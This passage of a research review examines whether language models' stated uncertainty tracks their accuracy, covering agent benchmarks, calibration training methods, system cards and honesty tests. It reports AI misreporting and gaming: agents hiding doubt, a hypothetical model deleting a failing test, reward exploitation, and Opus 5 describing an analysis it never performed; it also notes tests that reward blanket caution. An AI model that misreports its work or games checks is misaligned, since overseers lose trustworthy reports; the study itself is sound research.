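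In a test he had planned in advance, Wang found that models with a larger MIRROR gap did not fail more often once he took their accuracy into account. He reads this as a sign that self-knowledge and action are separate, but the result would be the same if the gap didn't measure self-knowledge. The study does show that telling these models where they were weak didn't make them hand over the work, which is a narrower finding than the one in its title.

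### Agents that meet conflicting evidence

An agent may also learn during a task that it was wrong. In *Accurate but Not Humble*, Sun, Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) looked for questions where a model gave a wrong answer without tools and kept that answer when asked to confirm it. They then gave each question to an agent built on the same model, with tools such as web search that could find evidence against its belief. They tested five combinations of a model and a harness, the software that runs the model step by step and connects it to its tools.

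They scored three behaviours:

- *Identify* measures whether the agent notices the conflict before its final answer.
- *Solve* measures whether it makes a new tool call after noticing, never repeats a call exactly and finishes the task.
- *Escalate* is the share of wrong final answers in which it admits any remaining uncertainty.

Claude Code, running Claude Sonnet 4.6, had the clearest gap between detecting conflicts and reporting uncertainty. On BrowseComp, a set of difficult web searches, its Identify score was 90 out of 100. The score combines the share of conflicts it detected with the share of its detections that were correct. It got 55.2% of the 116 conflict questions right, and none of its wrong answers, about 52 in total, mentioned any uncertainty.

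An agent may give a wrong answer without expressing doubt because it has no doubt left. For example, it might believe a treaty dates from 1912, find one web page that gives 1914 and another that gives the correct date, 1913, and decide after some thought that 1914 is right. Sun and colleagues didn't measure agents' confidence at the end, so they can't separate such honest mistakes from concealed doubt. The Solve score, 37.9% for Claude Code on BrowseComp, also penalizes long searches heavily, because a single repeated call counts as a failure.

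Next, they added a short clause to the prompt asking the agent to consider other readings of the evidence and name unresolved conflicts. The table shows the effect on MoNaCo, a set of questions that require information from many documents.

| Agent | Uncertainty admitted in wrong answers, before | After the clause | Accuracy, before | After the clause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenHands with GPT-5 | 1.6% | 60.7% | 30.1% | 23.2% |
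| Claude Code | 13.9% | 60.8% | 8.3% | 3.7% |
| Qwen-Agent with Qwen3.5-9B | 16.7% | 44.9% | 26.9% | 25.9% |

The agents could evidently express uncertainty when asked. Whether they did so selectively is unknown, because Escalate counts only wrong answers, and an agent that hedged every answer, like the uniform model, would get a perfect score on it. The loss of accuracy may have several causes, including the marking, which gives no credit to an agent that declines to choose between two conflicting dates. On BrowseComp, however, Claude Code's accuracy rose slightly, from 55.2% before the clause to 56.0% after it.

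Some groups were very small, with only 11 conflict questions for Claude Code on GAIA, a benchmark for general assistants. The GPT-5 judge that scored the agents agreed with the majority of three human annotators on 70% of Identify labels and 72% of Escalate labels. The Identify scores also compare conflict questions with separate questions with no known conflict, so an agent might have reacted to some other difference between them. These problems make small differences meaningless, but they are unlikely to account for a jump from 1.6% to 60.7%.

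### Why confidence can guide a choice but not a task

In the multiple-choice experiment, the model read the options, one of which was to abstain, and answered with a single number, with no intermediate steps between its confidence and its decision. An agent, by contrast, has to notice a problem, take it into account several steps later, and think of a response that nobody has listed for it. A confidence signal could be strong enough to influence the next token and still have no effect on the agent's final report.

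Length can't be the only reason, however. Sun and colleagues also gave agents simple factual questions along with two passages that contradicted each other. The agents didn't need to search for the conflict because it was in the prompt, yet OpenHands with GPT-5 admitted uncertainty in only 3.3% of its wrong answers. Those tasks included no invitation to do so, whereas the multiple-choice experiment had a numbered option for abstaining and a prompt that recommended it. A single clause also had a large effect on the agents. An explicit invitation to act on doubt may matter as much as how soon the action follows.

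The studies also tested different kinds of information. Kumaran and colleagues measured confidence in a single answer, whereas Wang gave models their average scores in whole subjects. A model that scores 40% in arithmetic may still be right to do an easy sum itself. To use the score well, it has to recognize that a task involves arithmetic and judge how hard the sum is compared with the ones it got wrong. Ignoring the score would be a fault only if the model had no better information about that sum.

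None of these studies tested the same model on both kinds of task with the same measure of confidence, so this explanation is still a guess. It suggests that written doubt could be useful, because an agent that notes "the two sources disagree on the date" will read the note again at later steps. If deleting the note made the agent less likely to check the date, the note would be functional even if no user ever saw it.

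A model's description of its own character is a poor substitute for such tests. *The Personality Illusion* (2025) reports that models' self-described traits don't predict their behavior. If that holds for caution, a model that describes itself as careful may be just as likely to submit the visa form as one that doesn't.

### Using confidence to decide when to look something up

Yona, Geva and Matias argue in their 2026 paper on metacognition that faithful uncertainty should guide an agent's use of tools. An agent that can detect when it lacks an answer can search in those cases and rely on memory in the rest.

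The ten answers from the calibration example can show how much a model gains by using its confidence to decide when to search. Suppose each right answer earns 1 point, each search deducts c points, and a search always finds the right date. Without searching, both models score 7. The selective model can look up the three answers to which it gives 60% confidence, which corrects two errors, leaves one, and scores 9 − 3c. The uniform model has no basis for choosing which answers to look up, so it must search for all of them or none. Searching for all of them scores 10 − 10c. Of the three policies, the selective model's scores highest if c is between 1/7 and 2/3.

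More generally, if memory is right with probability p and a search with probability q, searching pays when

q − p > c.

With q = 0.95 and c = 0.2, the agent should search whenever its confidence p is below 75%. This rule requires p to be calibrated, not just well ordered, because it compares p with a fixed number.

The argument is weaker when the penalty for searching is small. If it is below 1/7 in the example, the agent does better to look up everything, which requires no knowledge of itself. Confidence is more useful when the alternative to acting alone is burdensome, such as interrupting a user or waiting for an expert.

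A more serious objection is that a model can be sure of a wrong answer. The selective model would never look up its tenth answer, which is wrong, because it is 90% confident in it. Sun and colleagues chose their conflict questions because the models stood by wrong answers to them. An agent that searched only when in doubt would have had little reason to look those questions up and might never have found the evidence against its belief. Faithful uncertainty can't help with such honest mistakes. A developer could reduce the danger by having the agent also check a random sample of its confident answers, or every high-stakes answer.

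The rule also requires an estimate of q, the reliability of the search results. An agent that trusts outside information too readily could replace a right answer with a wrong one. Gemma followed an adviser who was no more accurate than a coin toss, which shows that this can happen. The agent would need to weigh its confidence against the source's reliability again after the search.

An agent's behaviour can depend on its confidence even when its wording doesn't. A developer with access to answer probabilities can write software that triggers a search whenever they fall below a threshold, however confident the text sounds. Wording that reflects the model's confidence matters more when a person, or another program that can see only the text, has to decide what to check.

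## Whether training can make expressed uncertainty functional

Developers can train a model to word its answers to reflect its confidence. But the model may learn only to sound doubtful when it sees cues, such as rare names, that accompanied doubt in the training examples. Its scores on similar questions would rise in either case. New subjects and tasks are a harder test because those cues may mislead there. A model could still pass by relying on cues, since rare names make questions harder in most subjects, but if it fails, its expressions of uncertainty won't help users much.

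### Imitating hedges built from repeated answers

One approach trains a model on its own answers after adding suitable hedges to them. Eikema, Ilia and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty*, call their version Faithful Uncertainty Tuning. It builds each training example in five steps:

1. Sample an answer from the model, such as "It was 1912".
2. Split the answer into separate claims. (The researchers skipped this step, because at least 98% of the answers made a single claim.)
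3. Set the confidence in the claim to the share of the model's other answers that don't contradict it.
4. Find the phrase for that confidence in a table drawn from studies of how people use such phrases. "Likely" covers 0.55 to 0.70, for instance, and "certain" covers everything above 0.90.
5. Rewrite the answer with the phrase in it.

Suppose that six of ten answers to the treaty question give 1912 and the other four each give a different year. Each 1912 answer agrees with five of the other nine, so its confidence is 0.56 and the training example becomes "It is likely that the treaty was signed in 1912." Training on thousands of these examples teaches the model to write the hedge without first sampling ten answers. The method doesn't check answers against a key, so the model would learn to state its consistent mistakes with certainty.

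Training raised the faithfulness score of OLMo2 13B from 0.52 to 0.78 on PopQA, the set of factual questions used for training. Asking the untrained model to express its uncertainty raised the score only to 0.58. The trained model also scored 0.76 and 0.77 on two other question sets, but these also ask for short facts, so they are only a mild test of transfer. Accuracy fell by 0.4 to 3.6 points, depending on the question set and the way of adding hedges.

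Some of the resulting hedges are strange. In 54% of its PopQA answers, the trained model gave an answer and described it as impossible or almost impossible. In the treaty example, a user asks for the date, and when no other sample supports the model's answer of 1914, the reply becomes "It is impossible that the treaty was signed in 1914". A person that unsure would say "I don't know", but this reply counts as a success under the faithfulness score because its wording matches the model's low confidence.

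CalibSFT, the method in Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, trains on stated numbers and does use an answer key. The researchers sampled 50 answers to each maths problem from Qwen3-8B and gave each answer the target

target = 0.5 × q + 0.5 × z,

where q is the share of the 50 answers that were right, and z is 1 if this answer was right and 0 if it was wrong. If 60% were right, each right answer gets a target of 0.8 and each wrong one 0.3. The average is 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.6, so the targets match the model's success rate on the problem and still separate its right answers from its wrong ones. The model learns to state confidence from all the answers but learns to reason only from the right ones.

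The training worked on maths but not on other subjects. Outside maths, calibration error fell from 47 points to 25, but AUROC also fell, from 0.66 to 0.61. The model had learned to state lower confidence in general, and its confidence scores had become a worse guide to which answers were wrong.

### Rewarding calibrated confidence

Reinforcement learning can reward a model's confidence directly. Wang and colleagues build on RLCR, a method from Damani and colleagues, which uses the reward

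R = z − (c − z)².

Here z is again 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and c is the confidence the model states.

| Stated confidence | Reward if right | Reward if wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1 − 0.01 = 0.99 | 0 − 0.81 = −0.81 |
| 60% | 1 − 0.16 = 0.84 | 0 − 0.36 = −0.36 |
| 30% | 1 − 0.49 = 0.51 | 0 − 0.09 = −0.09 |

The second term is the squared-error penalty, and z adds a point for a correct answer so that a model can't score best by deliberately answering wrong with 0% confidence. A model that honestly reports its probability p of being right has an expected score of p − p(1 − p) = p². At 60% that is 0.36, while the deliberate error scores 0.

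Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on maths problems, then tested it on eight sets of maths problems and eight sets of other questions, such as trivia and reading comprehension. The table shows their results.

| Training | AUROC, maths | AUROC, other | Calibration error, maths | Calibration error, other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None added | 0.72 | 0.66 | 34 points | 47 points |
| Reward for right answers only | 0.73 | 0.64 | 32 points | 52 points |
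| CalibSFT | 0.80 | 0.61 | 14 points | 25 points |
| RLCR | 0.82 | 0.69 | 14 points | 31 points |
| CalibSFT, then RLCR | 0.86 | 0.71 | 9 points | 18 points |

RLCR transferred better than imitation, since AUROC also rose outside maths. But most of the benefit was in maths, the subject used for training. Even the best combination gained 0.14 on maths and only 0.06 elsewhere.

Imitation seems to help mainly by preparing the model for reinforcement learning. Before training, Qwen3-8B and two other models stated a confidence below 50% in fewer than 5% of their responses, including on problems they got wrong. Wang and colleagues prove that how often a model states a confidence value limits how much reinforcement learning can change its use of that value. After RLCR alone, the model's success rate was 39.1% lower on a hard maths set than on an easier one, but its average confidence was only 9.7%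 lower. CalibSFT first trains the model to use the whole confidence scale, so that it states low values often enough for the reward to reinforce them.

Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly*, used the same reward in a different form, giving 2c − c² for a right answer and −c² for a wrong one. Calibration error on factual questions fell from 38 points to 5, and accuracy rose slightly, from 34.5% to 35.8%. A model that always stated 36% confidence could match that calibration error, but its squared error would be 0.36 × 0.64, or 0.23. The trained model's squared error was 0.166, so its confidence must also have been higher on average for right answers than for wrong ones.

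In a second experiment, they trained a model to write a marker in the middle of its reasoning whenever it was unsure of a fact. A right answer earned 5 points without the marker and 3.5 with it, and a wrong answer earned 0 points with the marker and −2 without it. In the earlier notation for a grader's response to hedging, R is −1.5 and W is 2, which are the signs that selective hedging requires. The marker changes the expected score by

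−1.5p + 2(1 − p) = 2 − 3.5p,

so it pays whenever the chance of being right is below 57%. No style of writing can change that sum, because the grader has the answer key.

After training, the marker appeared in 59% of wrong answers across six question sets, up from 38%. Accuracy rose from 18% to 29%, but much of that gain may have come from formatting, because the share of responses that ended with an answer in the required format rose from 59% to almost 100%. A probe also used the activations around the marker to decide whether to search for evidence. This system sent 88% of wrong answers to a search, up from 15%. Of the answers it sent, 83% were wrong, though this partly reflects the fact that most of the model's answers were wrong.

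### Rewarding a model for judging its own confidence

In Liu, Caciularu and colleagues (2026), *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs*, the reward also depends on how well the model assesses itself. The model states a confidence for every sentence of its answer. The researchers compare these numbers with the agreement between repeated answers and compute F, the share of sentences for which the two roughly match. They also ask the model to predict F, and score the prediction as

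Z = 1 − (predicted F − actual F)².

Training strengthens an answer according to how far its reward exceeds the average reward for answers to the same question. If an answer is more faithful than average, the method multiplies the faithfulness part of that excess by 1 + Z.

Suppose two answers each have a faithfulness reward 0.2 above average. If the model predicts F exactly for one of them, Z is 1 and the excess becomes 0.4. If it predicts 0.9 for the other when F is really 0.4, Z is 0.75 and the excess becomes 0.35. A badly wrong self-assessment therefore reduces the reward only slightly, and both answers get nearly double the usual credit for being faithful. Liu and colleagues mainly compare their method with training that has no multiplier, so some of the improvement may come from giving faithful answers more weight. Training with a fixed multiplier would be a fairer control.

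The transfer results are the best of any method here. The researchers trained models on 2,000 PopQA questions and tested them on ten question sets, including maths and science, using a refined version of the faithfulness score. For Qwen3-8B, reinforcement learning without the multiplier raised the score on PopQA from 0.53 to 0.75 but lowered it on six of the other nine sets. With the multiplier, the model scored at least 0.82 on all ten. Llama 3.1 8B gained less from the multiplier, averaging 0.77 without it and 0.84 with it.

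Liu and colleagues also trained models with Faithful Uncertainty Tuning and report that its benefits are largely confined to questions like those in its training data. Their results for Qwen3-8B don't fit this. After training on PopQA, the model scored 0.57 on PopQA and at least 0.66 on eight of the other nine sets. Imitation transferred too, but the scores were lower.

A model could also exploit the faithfulness reward by giving the same answer every time and claiming complete confidence in it, whether or not the answer is right. The full reward discourages this with separate terms for accuracy and for calibration against the facts. Qwen3-8B's accuracy was 55% before training and 57% after.

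The trained model states its confidence only as numbers. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite then rewrites each answer, adding hedges chosen to match those numbers. The hedges therefore depend on the trained model's confidence by design, and readers benefit as much as if the model had written them itself. But the experiment doesn't show that the model would hedge faithfully on its own.

### What a trained model tracks

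A trained model could base its confidence on its own state or on what it has learned about a type of question. To separate these possibilities, *LLMs Learn different forms of metacognition when trained to predict their own accuracy* (Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer, 2026) trained ten open-weight models to predict, before answering a multiple-choice question, the probability they would give to the correct option. On topics left out of training, the correlation between predicted and actual probability rose from 0.04 to 0.73.

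That rise overstates the effect of training, because the researchers measured confidence differently before and after it. They asked the untrained models to state their confidence as a number, but used a linear probe to read the trained models' estimates from their activations. Probes can often find a useful signal in an untrained model that it doesn't express in words. The trained models also lost the ability to answer questions, so the experiment shows what a model can learn to compute about itself, not what it would tell a user.

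Yax and colleagues then compared each prediction with two quantities. One was the model's accuracy, and the other was its consistency, which measures how concentrated its answers are:

consistency = 1 − H / log M,

where H is the entropy of the model's probabilities and M is the number of options. Suppose a model gives 97% to one wrong option out of four and 1% to each of the others. Its accuracy is 0.01, but its consistency is 0.88. Predictions based on consistency would be badly wrong on this question.

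The predictions followed accuracy more closely than consistency when the test questions resembled the training questions, and followed consistency more closely when they didn't. On arithmetic questions much like those in training, Qwen3.5-9B's predictions had a correlation of 0.99 with accuracy and 0.84 with consistency. On medical topics missing from training, the correlations were 0.81 with accuracy and 0.94 with consistency, and the model greatly overestimated its accuracy on questions where it reliably chose the same wrong option. Models trained on arithmetic also switched to following consistency when tested on science or medicine.

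Yax and colleagues infer that, near its training data, a model learns how well it does on a given type of question, as an outside observer could. Elsewhere it relies on how consistent its own answers are. If they are right, the model's predictions near its training data are more accurate but less functional. It is useful for a model to know that it does badly at long division, but that knowledge resembles the rule about rare names. Consistency is closer to the internal signal that the definition of "functional" requires, and it is also what transferred. However, it can't reveal honest mistakes, because the model gives those answers consistently too.

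A probe placed halfway through the network still tracked how consistent the model's answers were, so the predictions weren't simply copied from the final answer probabilities. But a model might also learn to use a question's surface features to guess how consistent its answers will be. Training one model to predict another's consistency would help show how much of the signal comes from the question.

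A small preregistered experiment on Gemma 3 4B illustrates how much the choice of training examples matters. In *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, Cacioli (2026) sampled ten answers to each of 2,000 trivia questions and set a confidence target between 5% and 95% based on how many were correct. To avoid teaching the model false answers, he kept only the 1,107 questions on which its most common answer was correct, which removed nearly all the low targets. After training, the AUROC of the model's stated confidence fell from 0.554 to 0.509, and the study ended there, as the registered plan required.

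In an unplanned follow-up, Cacioli put the other questions back, and the AUROC rose to 0.774. When he shuffled the targets between questions, it was 0.501, so learning the format doesn't explain the gain. With the unshuffled targets, the model stated either 5% or 95% on almost every question. It was right on 22.3% of the answers it marked 5% and 77.1% of those it marked 95%. A reader who checked only the answers marked 5% would check about half of all answers and find 77% of the errors.

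These two numbers are useful on trivia, but they may not come from self-assessment. On 85% of the training questions, the model had been right either every time or never, and Cacioli warns that it may have learned surface features of the two groups. His targets also depend on the answer key, although he calls them "self-consistency". An error that the model repeated ten times would get a target of 5%, whereas Faithful Uncertainty Tuning would label it certain. Cacioli's targets could therefore teach a model to give low confidence to errors it makes consistently, but the results from Yax and colleagues suggest that this effect extends little beyond questions similar to those in training. On MMLU, which wasn't in the training data, the AUROC rose only from 0.535 to 0.616. The training also lowered accuracy on trivia from 57.2% to 49.7%.

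### From one answer to a comparison

Steyvers, Belem and Smyth (2025), in *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models*, tested whether models trained to judge their confidence in single answers can also say which of two answers they are surer of, as people usually can. They trained GPT-4.1 mini and Llama 3.1 70B to state their confidence in a single answer, to choose which of two questions they were more likely to get right, or to do both. As in Faithful Uncertainty Tuning, the training targets came from the agreement between repeated answers. For single answers, they converted this agreement into the accuracy usually found at that level.

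The table gives the AUROC of GPT-4.1 mini's confidence in single answers on three sets of questions it hadn't been trained on, covering common misconceptions, medicine and law.

| Training | TruthfulQA | MetaMedQA | LegalBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.67 | 0.71 | 0.58 |
| Confidence in single answers | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.63 |
| Comparisons between questions | 0.63 | 0.69 | 0.58 |
| Both | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.66 |

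Training on single answers carried over to new subjects but not to comparisons, and training on comparisons didn't improve confidence in single answers. Training on both gave the best results in the table. Comparisons were scored by how often a model picked the question on which its repeated answers agreed more. On new subjects, training on both raised GPT-4.1 mini's average comparison score from 0.67 to 0.73 but lowered Llama's from 0.69 to 0.66.

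Steyvers and colleagues conclude that the models learn the two tasks as separate routines instead of using one signal for both. The failure to transfer is also compatible with a shared signal. If a model's stated confidence is a + b × s, where s is the shared signal, training on single answers could correct a and b without changing how the model uses s to choose between questions. Either way, developers can't assume that a model trained to state good percentages will also be good at choosing which of its answers to check first.

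Even when the effects of training carried over to a new subject, the model wasn't always well calibrated there. Training on single answers lowered GPT-4.1 mini's calibration error on the medical and legal questions but raised it from 10 points to 18 on TruthfulQA. The researchers also repeated the training without using the answer key to convert agreement among repeated samples into accuracy. On the subjects used for training, AUROC stayed about the same but calibration error was 27 points higher. Evidently, the ability to tell right answers from wrong ones came from the repeated samples, and the answer key only relabeled the numbers.

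### Training admissions of error

In late 2025, OpenAI described a method for training models to admit errors, which it calls "confessions". After answering, the model writes a separate report on whether it did what the user asked, and the reward for the report depends only on the report's honesty. Admitting a fault doesn't lower the reward for the answer, so the model doesn't need to hide the fault to protect that reward. These admissions also aren't a response to a user's annoyance, because no user has objected.

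A model could satisfy the grader just by sounding candid if the grader can't check the model's report on its own work. Suppose a model is asked to repair a program but deletes the failing test instead. A grader with access to the record of its work can reward a report that mentions the deletion and penalize one that doesn't. If the model invents a treaty date, however, the record may contain no sign of it, and a grader without the answer has to judge the report by how candid it sounds. The model could then learn to report some minor uncertainty every time. To prevent this, the grader would have to penalize false admissions as well as missing ones, for the same reason that hedges on right answers need a penalty.

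A confession also comes too late to change the answer it describes. Even an honest confession fails the third condition for being functional unless a person or program reads it and acts on it.

### Training against reasoning for show

Parekh and Goyal (2026), in *Drop the Act*, train models to stop writing once they have settled on an answer. They first cut each reasoning trace after every step and make the model answer immediately. Every step after the first cut that produces the correct answer counts as performative. If the model first answers correctly after step 4 of 10, for example, steps 5 to 10 are performative. They then train a probe to recognize such steps from the activations of a frozen copy of the original model. During reinforcement learning, a correct solution receives no reward if the probe's average score for its steps is too high.

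This definition does not count real corrections as performative. If a model calculates an invoice total as £412 and then corrects it to £421, the correct answer becomes available only with the correction, so nothing up to that point is performative. But a second calculation that confirms a correct total does count as performative, so the method risks discouraging useful checks.

On LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, the probe flagged 26.7% of traces after ordinary reinforcement learning and 7.6% with the filter. Penalizing length instead raised the share to 37.4%, so shorter traces weren't necessarily less padded. On school maths, the probe flagged only 0.6% of traces to begin with, so there was little to remove. On tasks that involved tools, the share of flagged planning blocks fell from 52.7% to 46.8%.

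Because the same probe shaped the training and measured the result, a model could have improved its score just by writing in ways the probe doesn't flag. Parekh and Goyal checked for this in several ways. On newly labelled traces, the probe still separated performative reasoning from the rest perfectly. A GPT-4.1 judge that never saw the probe's scores rated 73% of the filtered model's LiveCodeBench traces as faithful, compared with 49% without the filter. When another judge compared pairs of traces, it found the unfiltered one more padded only 57% of the time. The filter probably did remove some padding, and not just the signs the probe detects. But a judge that looks for padding can't measure whether the filter also removed useful checks.

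A drop in accuracy might reveal such a loss, but whether accuracy dropped depends on how it is measured. Parekh and Goyal's main figures compare the best scores reached during training, which were 30% without the filter and 37% with it. When the final models each gave their single most likely solution to the 131 test problems, the unfiltered model solved 28 and the filtered one 24. A difference of four problems could easily be chance, so it remains unclear whether the filter also removed checks that would have caught a mistake.

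## What developers report about their deployed models

Most of the training and steering experiments used small open-weight models. The main public record for the models most people talk to is the system card, a long report that a developer publishes with a new model. Developers can search a model's training data, read its private reasoning and record its activations on a scale nobody else can. But they also choose what to measure and what to publish, and outsiders can rarely repeat the work.

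### Tracing hedges to training data

According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, which the company gave only to selected partners, the model often answers questions about its experiences with phrases such as "I genuinely don't know what I am", and it sometimes raises the subject unprompted. Anthropic calls this hedging excessive and, in some cases, "overly performative".

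To find out where these hedges came from, Anthropic used first-order influence functions. They estimate how the probability of a phrase would change if one training document had counted slightly more. In the usual textbook form,

influence = gᵀ H⁻¹ d.

Here g is the direction the model's parameters would have to move to make the phrase more probable, and d is the direction that training on the document moves them. H measures how strongly the training data as a whole resists such a move, and simpler versions leave it out. The influence is large when training on the document also makes the phrase more probable.

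Suppose a document has an influence of 0.2 on the phrase "I genuinely don't know". Training without that document should multiply the phrase's probability by about e^(−0.2), or 0.82, which would lower it from 50% to 41%. A real document among billions would have a far smaller effect, so researchers mostly look at which documents rank highest. They don't retrain the model without those documents, so the result is an estimate.

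For Mythos Preview's hedges, the method often retrieved data about uncertainty over model consciousness and experience, which was meant to shape the model's character. Anthropic finds this unsurprising because it uses Claude's constitution, its published description of how Claude should behave, at several stages of training, and the constitution raises the same uncertainties.

The tracing is reasonable evidence about where the wording came from, though Anthropic gives no figures beyond "at high rates" and reports no comparison with other statements. Documents about a subject tend to influence any sentence on that subject, so a confident claim about the model's experience might trace back to the same data. The method estimates the effect of small changes, so it can't establish whether the hedges would disappear if Anthropic removed all the character data at once.

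Tracing is much less informative about function. Influence functions would lead back to texts containing "I'm not certain" whether the model uses the phrase only in its weak answers or in all its answers.

Anthropic also found that the hedges vary in wording and trace back to varied data, including examples of models explaining what they can do. It infers that the model is not only retrieving a memorized script. That seems right, but a model can hedge every answer in different words and still be no more informative than the uniform model.

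Anthropic considers hedging appropriate because the model probably can't introspect reliably, but it objects to how much the model hedges. Giving the same hedge every time can be correct when the uncertainty is constant. Someone who answers "I don't know" whenever a friend asks how a fair coin will land is perfectly calibrated, and needs no insight into their own mind to give that answer. Nobody knows the correct answers to questions about a model's experience, so nobody can test whether the model hedges when its answers are wrong.

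Other self-descriptions are easier to check. Eleos AI Research assessed two unfinished versions of Mythos Preview for Anthropic, using 259 interviews and some automated tests. When the model reported introspecting, it reliably added that it couldn't verify the report. In the automated tests, its statements about which harmless tasks it preferred only weakly predicted which ones it chose. This justified a general warning about its self-reports, but if the warning accompanies all of them, it can't help a reader tell which ones to distrust.

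### Rewarded uncertainty and reasoned uncertainty

A 2026 forum post, *Is Claude's genuine uncertainty performative?*, offers two explanations for Claude's hedges about itself. In the first, training rewards expressions of uncertainty or penalizes confident claims. In the second, Claude receives Anthropic's reasons for being uncertain, can disagree without penalty, and becomes uncertain because of those reasons.

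The post cites the constitution's invitation to Claude to question and challenge its contents as support for the second explanation. Comments by Kyle Fish, who works on model welfare at Anthropic, support the first. He told an interviewer that the company wanted Claude to express uncertainty that reflects the company's own, and that such answers are "overwhelmingly shaped by how we decide to train them".

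The post also argues that Anthropic came close to admitting in the Mythos Preview card that it trained the hedges directly, because Anthropic wrote that it would like to avoid doing so. That sentence could describe either a past mistake or a policy for the future. The post's quotation from the card also omits the passage on varied training data and the one that calls hedging appropriate, both of which count against the post's interpretation.

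The two explanations can both be true. A model trained on a document full of reasons can learn to repeat the reasons along with the conclusion. If the model's uncertainty depends on those reasons, it should change when they do. For example, if a user showed the model good evidence that its reports of its task preferences were accurate, the model should hedge those reports less and continue to hedge the rest. Neither Anthropic nor the post reports a test like this.

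The post's comparison with other developers' models is some evidence for the first explanation. Claude Opus 4.5 expressed uncertainty when asked the same question about itself, while GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro plainly answered no. These models learned from much the same public writing, so much of the contrast probably comes from differences in how the companies train them, which would explain the denials as much as the uncertainty.

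### Noticing an error without correcting it

The Mythos Preview card also describes a failure of reconsideration that Anthropic calls "answer thrashing". In a few training transcripts, the model tried to write one word or number, wrote a different one, recognized the mistake, and repeated it on the next attempt. It usually recovered, but occasionally it gave up and returned an empty answer. Anthropic estimates that this happens in about 0.01% of training transcripts, roughly 70% less often than in Claude Opus 4.6. The company previously attributed thrashing to wrongly labelled training answers, but it has since seen it on variable names in code and now suspects that memorized sequences are a broader cause.

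In the invoice example, such a model would write "Wait, that should be £421" and then enter £412 again. The admission is accurate, so it isn't merely performed, but the total stays wrong because the model's control fails even though its monitoring works. Anthropic averaged the activations over 40 such cases and found that patterns associated with words like "stubborn" and "outraged" rose at the first mistake and fell back when the model recovered. Anthropic didn't alter these patterns, so they may accompany the admissions without causing them.

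According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, people who tried the model before its July release found that it sometimes kept reconsidering an answer or rechecking one it had already verified, especially at higher effort settings. They also complained of confident, unsupported claims followed by "theatrical retractions", and of unprompted apologies for earlier replies. These are informal impressions without counts. A retraction may well be correct, but a hedge at the start would have been more useful to a user who acted on the original claim.

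### What the developers ask for

Both companies have published standards for expressing uncertainty. In its constitution, Anthropic asks Claude to acknowledge uncertainty when it is relevant and to convey neither more nor less confidence than it has, which is close to the definition of faithful expression. hugobowne's *Honesty & Hallucinations*, an online guide to the Mythos Preview card, adds that calibration, as the card uses the term, includes not guessing when confidence is low.

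OpenAI's Model Spec, its public rulebook for model behaviour, is more specific. The first version, from 2024, ranks the possible outcomes from best to worst:

1. a confident right answer
2. a hedged right answer
3. no answer
4. a hedged wrong answer
5. a confident wrong answer

Under this ranking, hedging lowers the rank of a right answer and raises the rank of a wrong one, as selective hedging requires. Later versions add that a model should mention its uncertainty when doing so would, or should, change what the user does, which resembles the third condition for a functional display.

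The reward models that Fein and colleagues tested mostly reversed the last two places, but none of them came from OpenAI, so the result doesn't show how OpenAI's own graders behave. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes using many worked examples to teach the model to apply the Model Spec, and reports that Astra adds fewer excessive or judgmental caveats than earlier models.

### What the honesty tests measure

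For factual questions, Anthropic uses AA-Omniscience, which covers 41 topics and allows no web search. The score is the share of right answers minus the share of wrong ones, and abstentions count as zero. Opus 5 scored 0.49. It gave 11% more right answers than Opus 4.8 and 6% more wrong ones. If these are percentage points, it abstained on about 17 fewer questions per 100.

This scoring uses the penalty rule that Kalai and colleagues proposed, with a threshold of 50%. Opus 5 scored higher than Opus 4.8, although a user who would rather have no answer than a wrong one might prefer Opus 4.8. A model can raise its score by learning more facts or by choosing better when to abstain, so the score doesn't separate knowledge from self-knowledge. It also doesn't account for hedges.

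OpenAI tested Astra on conversations in which users had flagged factual errors by earlier models. It measured how often replies contained any error and how often they repeated the flagged one. An error counted whether or not the reply hedged it. Astra did substantially better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on both measures.

Another test, MASK, comes closer to measuring faithful expression. It elicits a model's belief, then checks whether the model contradicts that belief under pressure from a user or its instructions. On 904 prompts, Opus 5 contradicted itself slightly more often than Mythos Preview and Sonnet 5, and less often than the other Claude models in the comparison. But MASK compares one statement with another, and a model could overstate its confidence in both.

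Several other tests reward caution or candour and include only cases where it is the right response. The table shows how a model would score if it behaved that way regardless of the case.

| Test | Reported result | A model that always does the cautious thing |
|---|---|---|
| Questions with a false premise | Claude Opus 4.7 pushed back on 77.2% | 100%, by disputing every premise |
| Running commands in an unfamiliar tool, scored from 1 to 5 | Opus 5 scored close to 5 | Close to 5, by always reading the documentation first |
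| Deciding whether to take a healthy machine out of service | Opus 5 was right every time | Right every time, by never acting |
| Tasks that need a search tool that isn't working | GPT-5.6 Sol failed to mention the problem 10 times as often as Astra | No failures, by always warning that it couldn't search |

Anthropic acknowledges this weakness in the machine test. Opus 4.7 scored higher than the more capable Mythos 5 because it was more hesitant to act in general, not because it investigated more thoroughly. The tests are still useful, since the second and third measure what a model does as well as what it says. To distinguish a model that adapts to each case from one that always behaves the same way, each test would also need cases where the premise is true, the command is safe to run, the machine is faulty or the search works.

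Scores on such tests may not predict performance on harder judgments. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, thezvi quotes Anthropic's account of teams that used Mythos 5.2, a newer model, on difficult scientific problems. The model helped capably with literature reviews and analysis but was "poorly calibrated with regard to novelty", overrating small variations on existing work.

### Doubt that stays in the reasoning

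Most of these tests score final answers, so they may miss the kind of problem Anthropic found when it reviewed Opus 5's training. Other Claude models summarized about 1.5 million training episodes and read about 400 in full, and people checked the notable findings. The clearest problem was that Opus 5 gave confident answers that its own reasoning didn't support. On a puzzle about folding a cube, Opus 5 picked B in its private reasoning as the typical answer to such problems and noted that the picture wasn't clear. In its reply, it gave B without a hedge and described an analysis of the cube's faces that it had never carried out.

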